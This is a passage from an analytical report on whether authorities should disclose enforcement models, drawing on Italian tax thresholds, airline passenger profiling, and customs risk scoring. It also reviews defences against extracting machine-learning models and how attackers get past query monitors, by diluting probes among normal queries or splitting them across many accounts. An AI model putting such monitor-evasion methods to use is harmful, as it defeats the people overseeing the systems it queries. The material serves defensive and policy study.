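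Each year, shortly before the tax season, the agency released a free program called Gerico. Firms entered their figures and saw their presumed revenue before filing. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) reports that the program contained the coefficients B_j and that the agency published most details of the estimation in technical reports.

Gerico was like a prediction API with free, unlimited queries. Even without the technical reports, a firm could have solved for the coefficients of its own cluster, as one can with a logistic regression. It had little reason to do so, since the program already gave it the one number it needed. The agency kept part of the rule secret, including how likely it was to audit a firm that fell short of that number.

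### Clustering at the threshold

Santoro and Fiorio studied about 23,000 manufacturing firms in the 2005 tax year. They found that many firms had declared almost exactly the output the agency presumed, which produced a large spike at 1 in the ratio of declared to presumed output.

Santoro and Fiorio also compared firms with different degrees of protection from audits. Until 2006, a firm with full accounts could not be audited under the scheme for a single year's shortfall. Among firms at or below the threshold, those with this protection declared about 3% less, relative to their presumed output, than firms with simplified accounts. But the difference shrank and became statistically insignificant when they included more firms close to the threshold. They call their results descriptive because the data didn't allow a proper test of cause and effect.

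Di Gregorio and colleagues had far more data, with over 26 million files from 4.7 million taxpayers for the tax years 2007 to 2016, including every file for the first four years. They used the pattern of declarations further above the threshold to estimate how many firms would have declared each amount if the threshold had not existed. They found 9.56 extra files for every file they expected between the threshold and 1% above it, and fewer files than expected just below it.

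Firms could in principle have reached the threshold by producing more, but the timing makes this unlikely. Gerico came out months after the end of the year the figures covered, when a firm could change only what it reported. The agency also updated each sector's model at least every three years. If firms had been adjusting their production, the clustering should have grown between updates as they learned the updated model's thresholds, but it didn't.

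Clustering was also stronger where evasion was easier or more common. Sole traders clustered more than corporations, which must keep stricter accounts. Businesses that sold to the public clustered more than those that sold to other firms, whose records can reveal a missing sale. Provinces with more evasion on other measures, such as undeclared buildings and unpaid television tax, had more clustering.

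A firm at the threshold had therefore declared enough to gain the exemption, but may still have hidden a lot of revenue. In an earlier presentation, also titled *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) estimated that if all firms had faced only the lower audit risk above the threshold, they would on average have hidden revenue worth more than a third of the median profit.

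### Lowering the threshold instead

Firms could also gain the exemption by reporting smaller inputs, which lowered their presumed revenue. Gerico let firms try different figures in advance. Santoro and Fiorio point out this weakness and add that audits of inputs were very rare until at least 2006.

The tax system made some of these changes unattractive. Suppose the model presumes €1.20 of revenue for each euro spent on materials. A firm that conceals €10,000 of materials lowers its threshold by €12,000 and can safely declare that much less revenue. But it also loses a €10,000 deduction, so its taxable profit falls by only €2,000. If the model presumes €0.80 per euro instead, the threshold falls by only €8,000 while the firm still loses the €10,000 deduction, so its taxable profit rises by €2,000.

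Di Gregorio and Paradisi call this the "cost adjustment trap". They note that some coefficients were below one, and that the agency also checked whether a firm's figures were plausible in relation to each other. They conclude that firms responded mainly by changing their reported revenue. A firm can, however, understate inputs such as floor space without giving up a deduction, and an inspector would have to visit the shop to measure it.

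A similar scheme in Greece shows how the choice of threshold affects what people manipulate. Greece suspended audits for a year for small firms whose profit margin (profit divided by revenue) met a target. A firm can raise its margin by cutting its reported revenue and costs by the same amount, without declaring more profit. According to a study cited by Di Gregorio and Paradisi, firms that joined the scheme reported 55% to 70% more taxable profit but up to 40% less revenue. The treasury gained income tax but could have lost some sales tax because firms reported less revenue.

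### Why disclosure can raise or lower revenue

Disclosure gives firms opposite incentives. Those below the threshold have a reason to declare more, while those well above it learn that they can declare less without losing the exemption. Di Gregorio and colleagues analyse this with a model in which hiding revenue also has a cost of its own, such as the trouble of keeping false accounts. A firm that hides an amount e gains

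τe(1 − γp) − c(e),

where τ is the tax rate, p is the probability of an audit, γ is the multiple of the evaded tax that the firm pays if caught, and c(e) is the cost of hiding e.

Suppose the tax rate is 25%, a firm that is caught pays double the evaded tax, and hiding e thousand euros costs 0.002e² thousand euros. A firm then gains most by hiding €40,000 if the chance of an audit is 18%, and €50,000 if it is 10%. The table compares a secret rule, under which every firm expects an 18% chance of an audit, with a disclosed threshold of €200,000, above which the chance drops to 10%.

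| True revenue | Declared under the secret rule | Declared with the threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €150,000 | €110,000 | €110,000 | None |
| €225,000 | €185,000 | €200,000 | +€15,000 |
| €245,000 | €205,000 | €200,000 | −€5,000 |
| €300,000 | €260,000 | €250,000 | −€10,000 |

All firms with true revenues between €220,000 and €250,000 declare exactly €200,000. A firm with €220,000 gains €3,200 whether it hides €40,000 at the higher risk or €20,000 at the lower one, so any firm with slightly more revenue prefers to declare the threshold amount. No firm declares between €180,000 and €200,000. The example reproduces both the spike and the gap in the Italian data.

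Whether the state gains depends on how many firms are in each group. If there is one firm for every €1,000 of true revenue, the firms that cluster at the threshold declare about €150,000 more in total than under the secret rule. Each firm above €250,000 declares €10,000 less, so 15 of them cancel the gain. Disclosure is more likely to benefit the state if few firms are far above their threshold. This favors predicting each firm's revenue separately, as Italy did, over setting one threshold for everyone. The disclosed rule also requires fewer audits, because the agency audits fewer firms above the threshold.

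### What the Italian reform showed

Italy never ran a secret version of the sector studies, so nobody could compare secret and disclosed versions directly. Di Gregorio and colleagues instead used the "reward regime", a reform that began in 2011 and increased the difference in audit risk at the threshold. Firms that declared enough revenue and passed the plausibility checks gained protection from further types of audit, and the agency had one year less to audit them. The government also told the agency to pay more attention to firms that did not qualify. Sectors joined at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had joined with those that had not yet joined. They followed 155 sectors, using firms that had filed in every year from 2007 to 2016.

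After a sector joined, firms that had been below the threshold declared more revenue and those that had been above it declared less, as the model predicts. Average declared revenue rose by 2.4% in the first year and by 20.4% in the sixth, or about 12% over the whole period. Firms offset part of this by reporting higher costs, but average gross profit still rose by 16.2%. The earlier presentation found that the gains in profit came mainly from firms that had been below the threshold.

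These results concern a larger difference in risk, not the choice between disclosure and secrecy. Di Gregorio and colleagues use a mathematical argument to connect the two questions. In their model, the first small difference in risk makes many firms move to the threshold, and each further increase moves fewer. Declared revenue is therefore a concave function of the difference, meaning that its curve gets less steep as the difference grows. If the curve is still rising at a moderate difference, it must have been rising all the way from zero. Since the reform raised declared revenue, the original disclosed rule must already have raised more declared revenue than a flat rule, under which all similar firms face the same risk.

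The argument holds only if the agency audits few of these firms, the reform did not raise the risk below the threshold too much compared with how much it lowered the risk above it, and true revenues follow a fairly ordinary distribution. Di Gregorio and colleagues consider all of this plausible for small businesses in Italy.

The result also may not generalize widely. The firms in the sample had filed for ten years in a row, and were larger and more compliant than average. Few of the skilled professions, such as law and medicine, had joined the reward regime by 2016. Only the sectors that joined at the start had been in the regime for six years by then, so the 20.4% comes from a small part of the sample.

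The flat rule is also a weak baseline, because a tax office with a secret model doesn't audit similar firms at random. It selects those that look most suspicious, as the DATE model did with customs declarations, and may recover much more money per audit. Di Gregorio and colleagues treat a secret rule as flat because taxpayers who don't know the criteria can't respond to them. They also leave the money from audits out of their calculation, which is reasonable when audits are few. The study is good evidence that disclosure can beat random audits, even when the random audits have a slightly larger budget, but it doesn't show whether an authority with an accurate secret model should publish it.

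### The estimated gain and its cost to firms

In the earlier presentation, Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimated the effect of disclosure more directly, but with stronger assumptions about how firms behave. They used the clustering and differences in local tax rates to infer what audit risk firms perceived and how strongly firms responded to it. They then calculated what the same firms would have declared if the risk had been constant, at a level between the two. By this estimate, disclosure raised average declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7% between 2007 and 2010. Firms that felt safer above the threshold declared less, but this offset less than a fifth of the gain.

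They also made a rough comparison with the scheme's cost. SOSE's entire output in 2010 was worth €12.6 million, and on that basis each euro spent on the sector studies brought in about €64 of income tax. The calculation counts only the public cost and leaves out the time that millions of firms had to spend filling in an extra set of forms every year.

To assess the effect on welfare, Di Gregorio and Paradisi divided the net benefit to firms by the net cost to the government. Firms above the threshold benefit from a lower audit risk, and firms below it lose from a higher one. These effects partly cancel out, and the ratio was small for all the risks they considered plausible. They concluded that the policy was viable, meaning that the state could raise more revenue without imposing a large net burden through the risk of audits.

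### When taxpayers believe the wrong rule

Italian firms knew their threshold exactly but had to guess the risk of an audit on either side of it, and they seem to have guessed about 50% too high. Di Gregorio and Paradisi's estimates imply that firms behaved as if the risk was 15.6% for those below the threshold and 10.8% for those above it. According to official figures they cite for the same period, the actual shares of taxpayers audited were 10.5% and 7.1%.

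Santoro and Fiorio suggest one reason, citing anecdotal evidence that tax consultants had spread the idea that an audit was automatic for anyone who declared less than the presumed amount. In the study's data, the actual risk for such firms was about 4%. The consultants were well placed to learn this because they saw the results of many clients' declarations, but they had little to gain from correcting a mistake that made clients more cautious.

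The outsiders' version of the rule was therefore wrong in a way that helped the agency, but an authority can't rely on such mistakes being helpful. If consultants had underestimated the risk, they would have spread the opposite mistake through the same channel. Such a false belief can also last only while few people test it, and anyone who declared too little and heard nothing for several years had some evidence against it.

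The US tax authority scores returns with a secret formula, the DIF score, to predict which audits would bring in additional tax. Santoro and Fiorio, citing an earlier study, report that many tax professionals claim to have worked out its main features. This is closer to extraction than anything in Italy, because the professionals would have had to infer the rule from their clients' audits. But claiming to know the main features is much weaker than having a copy whose fidelity has been measured. The professionals could be right about which deductions attract attention and still be unable to predict whether a particular return will be selected. They may also be recognising what any experienced auditor would find suspicious, which they could do without knowing anything about the formula.

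### Italy's present system

Italy replaced the sector studies with synthetic indices of fiscal reliability (ISA) from the 2018 tax year, as *Gli indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* (2025), a guide for businesses, explains. The indices give each taxpayer a reliability score instead of a revenue threshold. Italy still tells firms how its models rate them, and its Revenue Agency, Agenzia delle Entrate, has published the statistical method behind the score.

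A high score brings tax benefits, and the score also influences audits. ANCE's *ISA 2026 approvati correttivi e soglie premiali per il periodo d'imposta 2025* (2026), a notice from the Italian builders' association, reports that in April 2026 the agency confirmed the scores needed for the benefits, and that the scores are also used to analyse the risk of evasion. The system was still in use for the 2025 tax year, according to Agenzia delle Entrate's *Circolare N. 4/E* (2026). Italy has continued to disclose its assessments for more than 25 years, through a complete change of method. This suggests that the authority doesn't regard disclosure as a mistake, although it could also be because withdrawing information that firms expect is politically difficult.

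### Learning who is flagged at an airport

An Italian firm could reach the safe side of the threshold only by declaring more revenue, which generally meant paying more tax, so even a dishonest firm gave the state part of what it wanted. A rule that classifies people by signs of danger in their background has no such effect, because someone who learns that it classifies them as harmless can continue to behave as before.

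The US Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, first called CAPS and later CAPPS, was a rule of this kind. The aviation authority and Northwest Airlines completed the first version in 1998. When a passenger checked in, the system compared their data with a secret profile to calculate a threat index. It flagged the passengers with the highest values on each flight, reportedly 3% to 8%, and a few others at random. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, flagged passengers could expect questions and a search of their bags or clothing.

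Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a university course on law and technology, argued that this visible treatment undermined the secrecy of the profile. A passenger finds out on an ordinary, harmless trip whether the system flags them. Over several trips, a group can therefore learn which of its members the system rates as low-risk and rely on one of them, without finding out what the profile contains. This works even if the members can't easily change their own features.

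The group evades the system without extracting its model, because it learns the labels of only a few people and could not predict a stranger's. Chakrabarti and Strauss reconstructed the system's general design from news reports, interviews and leaks, without testing the real system, and guessed that its model was a neural network. Their argument doesn't depend on that guess, because it applies to any profile that gives the same person a similar score each time.

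### The comparison with random searches

Chakrabarti and Strauss compared the profile with a system that searches the same number of passengers at random. They assumed that basic screening catches an attacker 25% of the time and an additional search raises this to 75%. If s is the probability of an additional search, the attacker's chance of being caught is

0.25 × (1 − s) + 0.75 × s = 0.25 + 0.5s.

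If 8% of passengers are searched at random, s is 8% for everyone and the chance of being caught is 29%. Under the profile, 2% of passengers are searched at random and the remaining searches go to those with the highest threat indices. If the profile flags the attacker with probability C, s is 2% plus C, and the chance of being caught is 26% plus half of C.

The profile is therefore better than random searches if C is above 6%, and worse if C is lower. If it flagged 60% of attackers who had not tested the system, for example, it would help to catch 56% of them, almost twice as many as random searches. For an attacker it is certain not to flag, the chance of being caught falls to 26%.

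One trip without a flag doesn't provide that certainty, because the cut-off depends on who else is on the flight, just as a customs cut-off depends on the day's traffic. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated this with invented distributions of threat indices, since the real ones were secret. After a small number of trips without a flag, the simulated attacker was less likely to be caught under the profile than under random searches, even when the profile was good at telling attackers from other passengers.

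Their conclusion that any such profile is "less secure" than random searches goes further than the model supports. The simulated group could keep recruiting until it found someone the system did not flag. The detection rates of 25% and 75% were also arbitrary, as they acknowledge. With these rates, a successful test lowers the chance of detection by only three percentage points compared with random searches. The authority loses more by missing out on the benefit the profile would otherwise have had.

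They also cite reports that some of the September 2001 hijackers had earlier taken the flights they planned to attack, and regard this as evidence that terrorists already knew the method. But the hijackers could have had other reasons to rehearse, and the reports don't show that the group chose its members based on the results.

### When testing a system deters an attack

In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied that testing can also discourage an attacker. Suppose a lone attacker knows that basic screening would stop him 20% of the time and an additional search 85% of the time. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him, nobody is searched at random, and he will go ahead only if his chance of success is at least 25%.

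If the attacker doesn't test the system, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he goes ahead. If he does test it, there is a 60% chance he learns that he is flagged, and he gives up because his chance of success would be only 15%. There is a 40% chance he learns that he is not flagged, in which case he goes ahead and succeeds 80% of the time. Testing therefore lowers the overall probability of a successful attack from 41% to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

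The result depends heavily on his acting alone. If the group has two members and the profile rates them independently, the chance that at least one is not flagged is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The probability of a successful attack is then 0.64 × 0.8, or about 51%, so testing now helps the group. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples of deterrence exist for larger groups, but these would need different numbers or members whose ratings are linked.

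They doubt that the ratings would be independent. If the intelligence services know that two people are connected, the profile may flag both or neither. Chakrabarti and Strauss take the varied backgrounds of known terrorists as a sign that a group could usually find someone the profile misses. The disagreement is largely about how many different people a group can draw on and how much the authority knows about their connections, and neither paper has data on either point.

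The customs equivalent would be a smuggler with access to several importing companies. If the customs model rates each company on its own record, the smuggler can look for one that is rated as reliable. If the model also uses shared owners, addresses or brokers, a bad record at one company can affect the ratings of the others, and having more companies helps the smuggler less.

Both papers conclude that improving basic screening does more good than improving the profile. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, the probability of stopping an attacker is

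Q = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (C + (1 − C)r),

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates of basic screening and of the additional search, and r is the share of unflagged passengers searched at random. In their example, raising C by one percentage point increases Q by 0.65 points. Raising both detection rates by one point increases Q by a full point, because everyone goes through basic screening. With Chakrabarti and Strauss's numbers, better basic screening that catches 40% of attackers instead of 25% would raise the result for random searches from 29% to 42.8%.

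Identifying the right person is also useless if the search doesn't find anything. Martonosi and Barnett note that several of the September 2001 hijackers received additional scrutiny, but staff let all of them board. Staff were not looking for box cutters at the time, and the rules did not forbid them.

An officer's own judgement is harder to test in advance than a profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss describe how a US customs officer stopped Ahmed Ressam in December 1999 as he drove off a ferry from Canada with explosives in his car. A background check on the false name he was using had found nothing, but the officer searched the car because Ressam seemed nervous. One success is little evidence of how often such judgements are right, and officers also search many innocent people who are nervous for other reasons. But Ressam could not have learned from earlier, harmless crossings how he would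 behave with explosives in the car.

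## Defences and their costs

An officer's judgement is hard to copy because nobody can query it at will. The owner of a model can try to make the model equally hard to copy by returning less informative answers or by catching people who send suspicious queries. Researchers designed most of these defences for commercial prediction APIs, and several do little for a customs office because traders already see only a label. Authorities can also use defences that a company selling predictions would not, such as inspecting goods at random.

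### Returning less information

The simplest defence is to return only the label and refuse queries with missing features. This stops the equation-solving and path-finding attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, as well as the queries with missing fields that they used on Amazon. An attacker can still work from labels, but for logistic regressions this takes 20 to 100 times as many queries. Honest users who need the score also lose it, such as a bank that sends borderline applications to a member of staff. Customs officers need scores to rank declarations, so their office has to choose which staff see them.

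For neural networks, the evidence on withholding scores is mixed. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) tested copies of classifiers for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and found that scores raised the copies' agreement with the target by at most three percentage points. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect on photographs. With 50,000 queries, one copy's agreement with the target fell from 81% to 68% when the target returned only labels, and on a task with 100 classes it fell from 55% to 25%. Labels omit the probabilities the target gave to the other 99 classes. An inspect-or-release decision has only two classes, so the smaller effect in *PRADA* may be the better guide. In the *PRADA* digit experiments, withholding scores did more against evasion, reducing the share of images altered to fool the copy that also fooled the target from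 65% to 48%.

Rounding the confidence scores is a milder version of the same defence. BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of multiclass logistic regressions to four or five decimals, extraction worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, which still did far better than methods that use only labels.

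Rounding is a weak defence for logistic regression when the attacker can choose inputs that score near 0.5. The attacker computes ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small error in p changes the result by about the error divided by p(1 − p). Rounding to two decimals causes an error in p of up to 0.005, which changes the result by up to about 0.02 at p = 0.5 but can change it by more than 0.25 at p = 0.02. An attacker who can query near 0.5 therefore loses little precision and can average out the remaining error with extra queries, while one limited to ordinary declarations, most of which score close to zero, loses much more.

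For trees, the effect of rounding depends on how many leaves share the same rounded score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack on most of the classification trees, but the attack on the tax and email-importance trees held up until scores were rounded to two. Rounding scores did not affect the attack on regression trees. An owner could also round the amounts these trees predict, but that would do more harm to anyone who needs them.

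### Wrong answers and differential privacy

Some defences distort the probabilities a model returns, to spoil the training of a copy. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* that this is impossible when the model returns only a label. They describe an alternative by Zheng and colleagues that sometimes returns the wrong label for inputs near the decision boundary. Language models offer more room for distortion. The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) covers several methods that make a model's written answers less useful as training material. These methods have no equivalent for a customs office, which can't reword a fixed decision such as "release".

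Deliberately returning wrong labels misdirects enforcement. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 declarations and the office reverses 10% of all decisions. It releases five flagged consignments and inspects 95 unflagged ones, so inspections rise from 50 to 140. Reversing decisions only near the boundary does less harm, because the model is least certain there. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a rough copy of a model despite a similar defence by using inputs far from the boundary.

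*SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) concludes that defences of this kind either fail against an attacker who adapts or make the model less useful. It cites the argument that any reasonably accurate model leaks enough information for someone to extract it. The correct answers that honest users want are also what an attacker needs to train a copy.

Differential privacy during training protects the records but not the model, and its formal definition shows why. A training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D' that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

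P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D') ∈ S).

With a small ε, differential privacy prevents anyone from telling from the model whether a particular record was in the data, but it does not limit what they can learn about the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of an algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The algorithm is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover all the model's weights by solving equations. In a more realistic case, removing one declaration from a million might change a weight from 1.2001 to 1.2002. A little noise hides that change, but an attacker still learns that the weight is about 1.2.

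To protect the weights, the owner would have to make the answers of a model with a weight of, say, 1.2 hard to distinguish from those of one with a weight of 1.3. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this approach but leave open how it would work and how much noise the answers would need. The more the two models differ, the more the noise has to blur decisions that should be different.

### Extraction warnings for decision trees

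An owner can leave the answers alone and watch the queries instead. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, estimate how much of a decision tree each user could have learned so far. Their first method trains a tree on the user's queries and answers, then checks how well it sorts a set of validation records into classes. It measures this by information gain, the reduction in entropy (uncertainty about the class) once the tree has sorted the records. The user's extraction status is

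100 × (information gain of the user's tree) / (information gain of the owner's tree).

Suppose half of the validation records are "inspect" and half "release", so each record carries one bit of uncertainty. The owner's tree separates them perfectly, for an information gain of one bit. The user's tree splits them into two equal groups, each 90% pure, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Its gain is therefore 0.53 bits, and the status is 53%. But the user's tree already agrees with the owner's on 90% of the records, so an owner who treats the status as a measure of fidelity will react too late.

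The second method records the lowest and highest value the user has submitted for each feature in each leaf, and calculates how much of the feature space these ranges cover. It needs less computing power but can't handle categorical features such as country and commodity codes.

Both methods can combine the queries of several users. In a test with ten simultaneous path-finding attacks, the second method gave a status of 28% for a single user, 51% for the best-informed group of three and 69% for the best-informed five, after 1,000 queries each. Checking every possible group soon becomes impractical, since 133,000 importers form almost nine billion pairs. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore build the group greedily, adding whichever user contributes the most new information.

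Juuti and colleagues did not measure false alarms, but they suspect there could be many, because honest clients may also explore a large part of the feature space. A large customs broker would probably set off a false alarm just by serving clients in many trades.

### Monitors that look for unnatural queries

Other monitors look for queries that seem artificial. PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier one with the same label. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who creates queries by altering earlier ones in fixed steps repeatedly produces the same few distances. Once PRADA has recorded about 100 distances for a user, it tests whether they fit the curve.

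In tests on handwritten digits, the detector PRADA caught the attack by Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries and a random-direction variant after 130 to 140, with no false alarms. It took 5,560 queries to detect the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which begins with random inputs. On traffic signs, PRADA missed the random-direction attack unless the researchers made it more sensitive. It then raised many false alarms about honest users who submitted successive photographs of the same sign, as a car's camera would.

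VarDetect, a monitor by Pal and colleagues, uses a neural network to compress each image into 32 numbers and compares a user's last 100 queries with the training data. HODA uses versions of the target model saved at different stages of its training. It counts an image as easy if the early versions already give it its final label. Honest users submit many easy images and attackers very few, so HODA compares each user's mix of easy and hard images with the normal mix.

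Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared the three monitors on a model that classifies small photographs. They tested two attacks that alter real images from the target's field and two that use ordinary photographs from outside it.

| Monitor | Queries watched | Altered images detected | Ordinary photographs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 94–97% | 2–4% | 0.05% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 1–17% | 0.15% |
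| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 74–100% | 0.13% |
| HODA (11 versions) | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

These results favour HODA, but its inventors ran the comparison. They took the simulated honest users' images from the same test set they used to set HODA's threshold, and real users vary more. HODA also has to run each query through 11 models instead of one.

Detecting an attacker does not undo what they have already learned. Pal and colleagues allowed attackers up to 100,000 queries and used VarDetect to block them once it raised an alarm. On pictures of clothing, this reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on unrelated photographs from 81% to 12%, but reduced that of a copy trained on altered clothing images only from 85% to 76%. Of the inputs designed to fool the second copy, 63% also fooled the target, compared with 69% when there was no monitor. The defence would have done little to hinder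 an evader with some realistic data.

### Attackers who imitate honest users

An attacker who knows about a monitor can hide suspicious queries among normal ones. Juuti and colleagues estimate that escaping PRADA this way takes 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one. They call this a lower bound because they calculated which distances would be needed without producing the images, and several simple attempts to produce them failed. VarDetect detected most attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious, but missed them at 5%. HODA detected most diluted attacks if it ran long enough, but on one classifier it had difficulty detecting attackers whose queries were 10% ordinary photographs and 90% normal images.

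Splitting queries among accounts is easier still. Since PRADA starts testing at about 100 queries per user, someone with 100 accounts can send roughly 10,000 before the first test. For this reason, *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, ignores who sent each query. It estimates how probable each query is on its own and flags the improbable ones, so extra accounts don't help. The attacks in its evaluation, including one spread over 100 accounts, all use invented inputs. An attacker with real records would be much harder to catch this way.

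These results reflect a general limit on any monitor that sees only the queries. If P is the probability distribution of an honest user's queries and Q that of an attacker's, the monitor's detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than the total variation distance between P and Q, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the two distributions are the same, the distance is zero and the monitor flags attackers no more often than honest users.

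Diluting probes with normal queries has a similar effect. If one query in 1,000 is a probe, the distributions of an attacker's queries and a normal user's queries differ by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 over 100 queries. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% could catch at most 11% of such attackers within those 100 queries.

An attacker who imitates honest users has to give up the most informative queries, so a good monitor can still slow extraction considerably. In the earlier example, finding a price threshold took ten queries by bisection and about 2,000 at random. Cryptography may reduce even this benefit. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies how someone can learn from queries sent through an untrusted intermediary without revealing to it what they are learning, and reports that the work exposes limits of current defences. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful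 Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Hooda and colleagues, derives upper limits on the detection rates of monitors that keep a history of queries. It analyses attacks that search directly for an input that fools the model, so its limits concern evasion rather than extraction.

An importer who learns about the model from its own trade sends genuine declarations, so monitoring has nothing unusual to detect. Monitoring makes more sense for the screens where officers can look up scores, because invented declarations would stand out there. Even so, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If five of 5,000 officers are copying the model, a monitor that catches all five with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% also flags about ten honest officers.

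### Proving that a copy is a copy

Some defences work only after the theft. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give chosen, unusual answers to a set of secret inputs, then submits those inputs to a suspected copy. An unrelated two-class model with an even chance of matching each answer would match all 20 about once in a million times. But a copy trained on ordinary queries may never learn the unusual answers. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues cite work showing that watermarks do not reliably survive extraction.

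Dataset inference lets a model's owner test for copying without secret inputs. A model tends to be more certain about records it was trained on than about similar new ones, and a copy can inherit some of this difference. The owner checks whether the suspect model responds differently to the owner's training records than to comparable records that neither model was trained on. An independently trained model should show no difference.

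A company can use such evidence in court to stop a competitor from selling the copy, or to claim damages. Both methods require access to the suspect model. A competitor has to offer the copy publicly to make money from it, but a smuggler keeps it on a private computer. Even if investigators find the copy and prove where it came from, the rule is no longer secret, and the authority still has to replace its model.

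A watermark could help an authority trace a leak if each contractor received a version with different secret answers. Those answers should all be "inspect", though, because a smuggler could exploit a secret input that always leads to release.

### How many inspections to make at random

Random inspections already make an importer's labels less reliable, but they are useful to the authority mainly because they reach goods the model never flags. Suppose a customs office receives 10,000 declarations a week, of which 200 are false, and can inspect 500. If the model chooses all 500, they include 100 of the false ones. Its top 450 choices include 96, the top 400 include 91 and the top 250 include 70.

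The third column assumes that half of the fraudsters have learned how to avoid being flagged.

| Share of inspections made at random | Frauds caught, rule secret | Frauds caught, half evade the model | Inspection risk for unflagged goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 10% | 96.5 | 48.8 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 92.1 | 47.1 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 73.3 | 39.2 | 2.6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 5.0% |

In any one week, random inspections detect less fraud than inspections selected by the model, even when half of the fraudsters evade it. They are also a weak deterrent. If 10% of inspections are random, a smuggler who earns €10,000 from each undetected false declaration would still expect to profit unless the fine was above about €1.9 million.

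Random inspections help the office distinguish evasion from a real fall in fraud. When half of the fraudsters start to evade detection, the flagged inspections find 48 frauds a week instead of 96. The office can't tell from this drop whether those fraudsters are evading or have stopped. The 50 random inspections would find about 28 frauds a year before the change. Afterwards, they would find about 41 if the fraudsters had switched to evasion, and about 14 if half of all fraud had ended. Because the random sample is small, the difference is clear after a year but hard to see after a month.

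The table also leaves out what the model learns from the results of random inspections. In the earlier simulation with African customs data, these inspections made a large difference to revenue only in the country where trade changed fastest. A customs office with stable trade therefore uses them mainly as insurance.

The burden on honest traders depends on whether the office substitutes random inspections for some of the model's choices or adds them to the existing total. Replacing 50 of the model's choices with random ones raises the number of honest consignments inspected only slightly, from 400 to 403 or 404, although some of the inspections move to traders who gave no cause for suspicion. Adding 50 random inspections to the existing 500 catches one more fraud every two weeks and delays about 49 more honest consignments each week.

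### Retraining, delay and silence

Frequent retraining makes an attacker's old labels less useful only if the new model differs noticeably from the old one. Retraining can also bring back an old weakness. Once fraudsters stop declaring low prices, low prices no longer predict fraud, and the new model stops using them. The fraudsters can then go back to declaring low prices. An office can avoid this by keeping some older cases in the training data, but it will inspect more honestly declared low-priced goods in the meantime.

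Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues describe a more stable goal, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. A model is performatively stable if its predictions are still the best available after people have reacted to them, so retraining it on the new data would change nothing. Such a model no longer depends on surprise, but it may catch less fraud than a secret one that nobody has adapted to. Customs also has to check every new version before using it, and honest traders may find that the kind of goods it released last month now need an inspection.

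Delaying the answer slows attackers who need each result before they can choose the next query. Ten steps of bisection take ten months if every answer takes a month. Delay does not protect against an attacker who files many declarations at once and trains a copy on the results. A tax office can delay with little harm to honest taxpayers, who mostly hear nothing anyway. At customs, releasing the goods reveals the answer, so the office could delay it only by holding up honest trade.

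Customs can more easily hide why it inspected a shipment. If random and model-based inspections share one code, an importer can't exclude the random ones when trying to copy the model. But an honest trader whose paperwork regularly triggers the model then can't find and correct the error, and may have a legal right to be told the reason.

### Verified identities and features that are hard to fake

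Most monitors assume that each user has one account. HODA, for example, ties accounts to an email address or phone number, both of which are easy to get in bulk. An authority can demand more, such as company registration, a tax number and the names of the owners, and can then treat companies with the same owner as one user. These checks make it more expensive to test the model through shell companies, but they also make it slower to start a legitimate import business and require the authority to store more personal data. They can't stop separate companies from comparing their inspection records in private.

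An authority can also choose features that people can't easily change without changing their conduct. The weight from a port's own scales is harder to fake than the weight on a form, and a bank's payment record is harder to fake than an invoice. Knowing that the model uses such a feature helps a smuggler much less, so the defence still works after a leak.

Features that are hard to fake may predict fraud less well while the rule is secret. Suppose a model that uses declared prices catches 100 frauds a week at first and 60 once fraudsters have learned the rule, while a model without them catches 80 either way. The second model catches more fraud overall if fraudsters know the rule more than half of the time. Collecting independent measurements also costs money. Some features that are hard to fake are unfair to new companies. A long record of honest trade takes years to build, so a model that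 relies on it will select new companies for inspection more often, including honest ones.

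## Secrecy, the duty to explain and the law

An authority can protect its enforcement model by hiding a rule, a score or the reason for an inspection, but only where the law allows it. US authorities have wide freedom to keep their selection rules secret. European judges have also let authorities withhold rules from the public, but have required that someone outside the authority be able to check them.

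### Audit rules in US tax law

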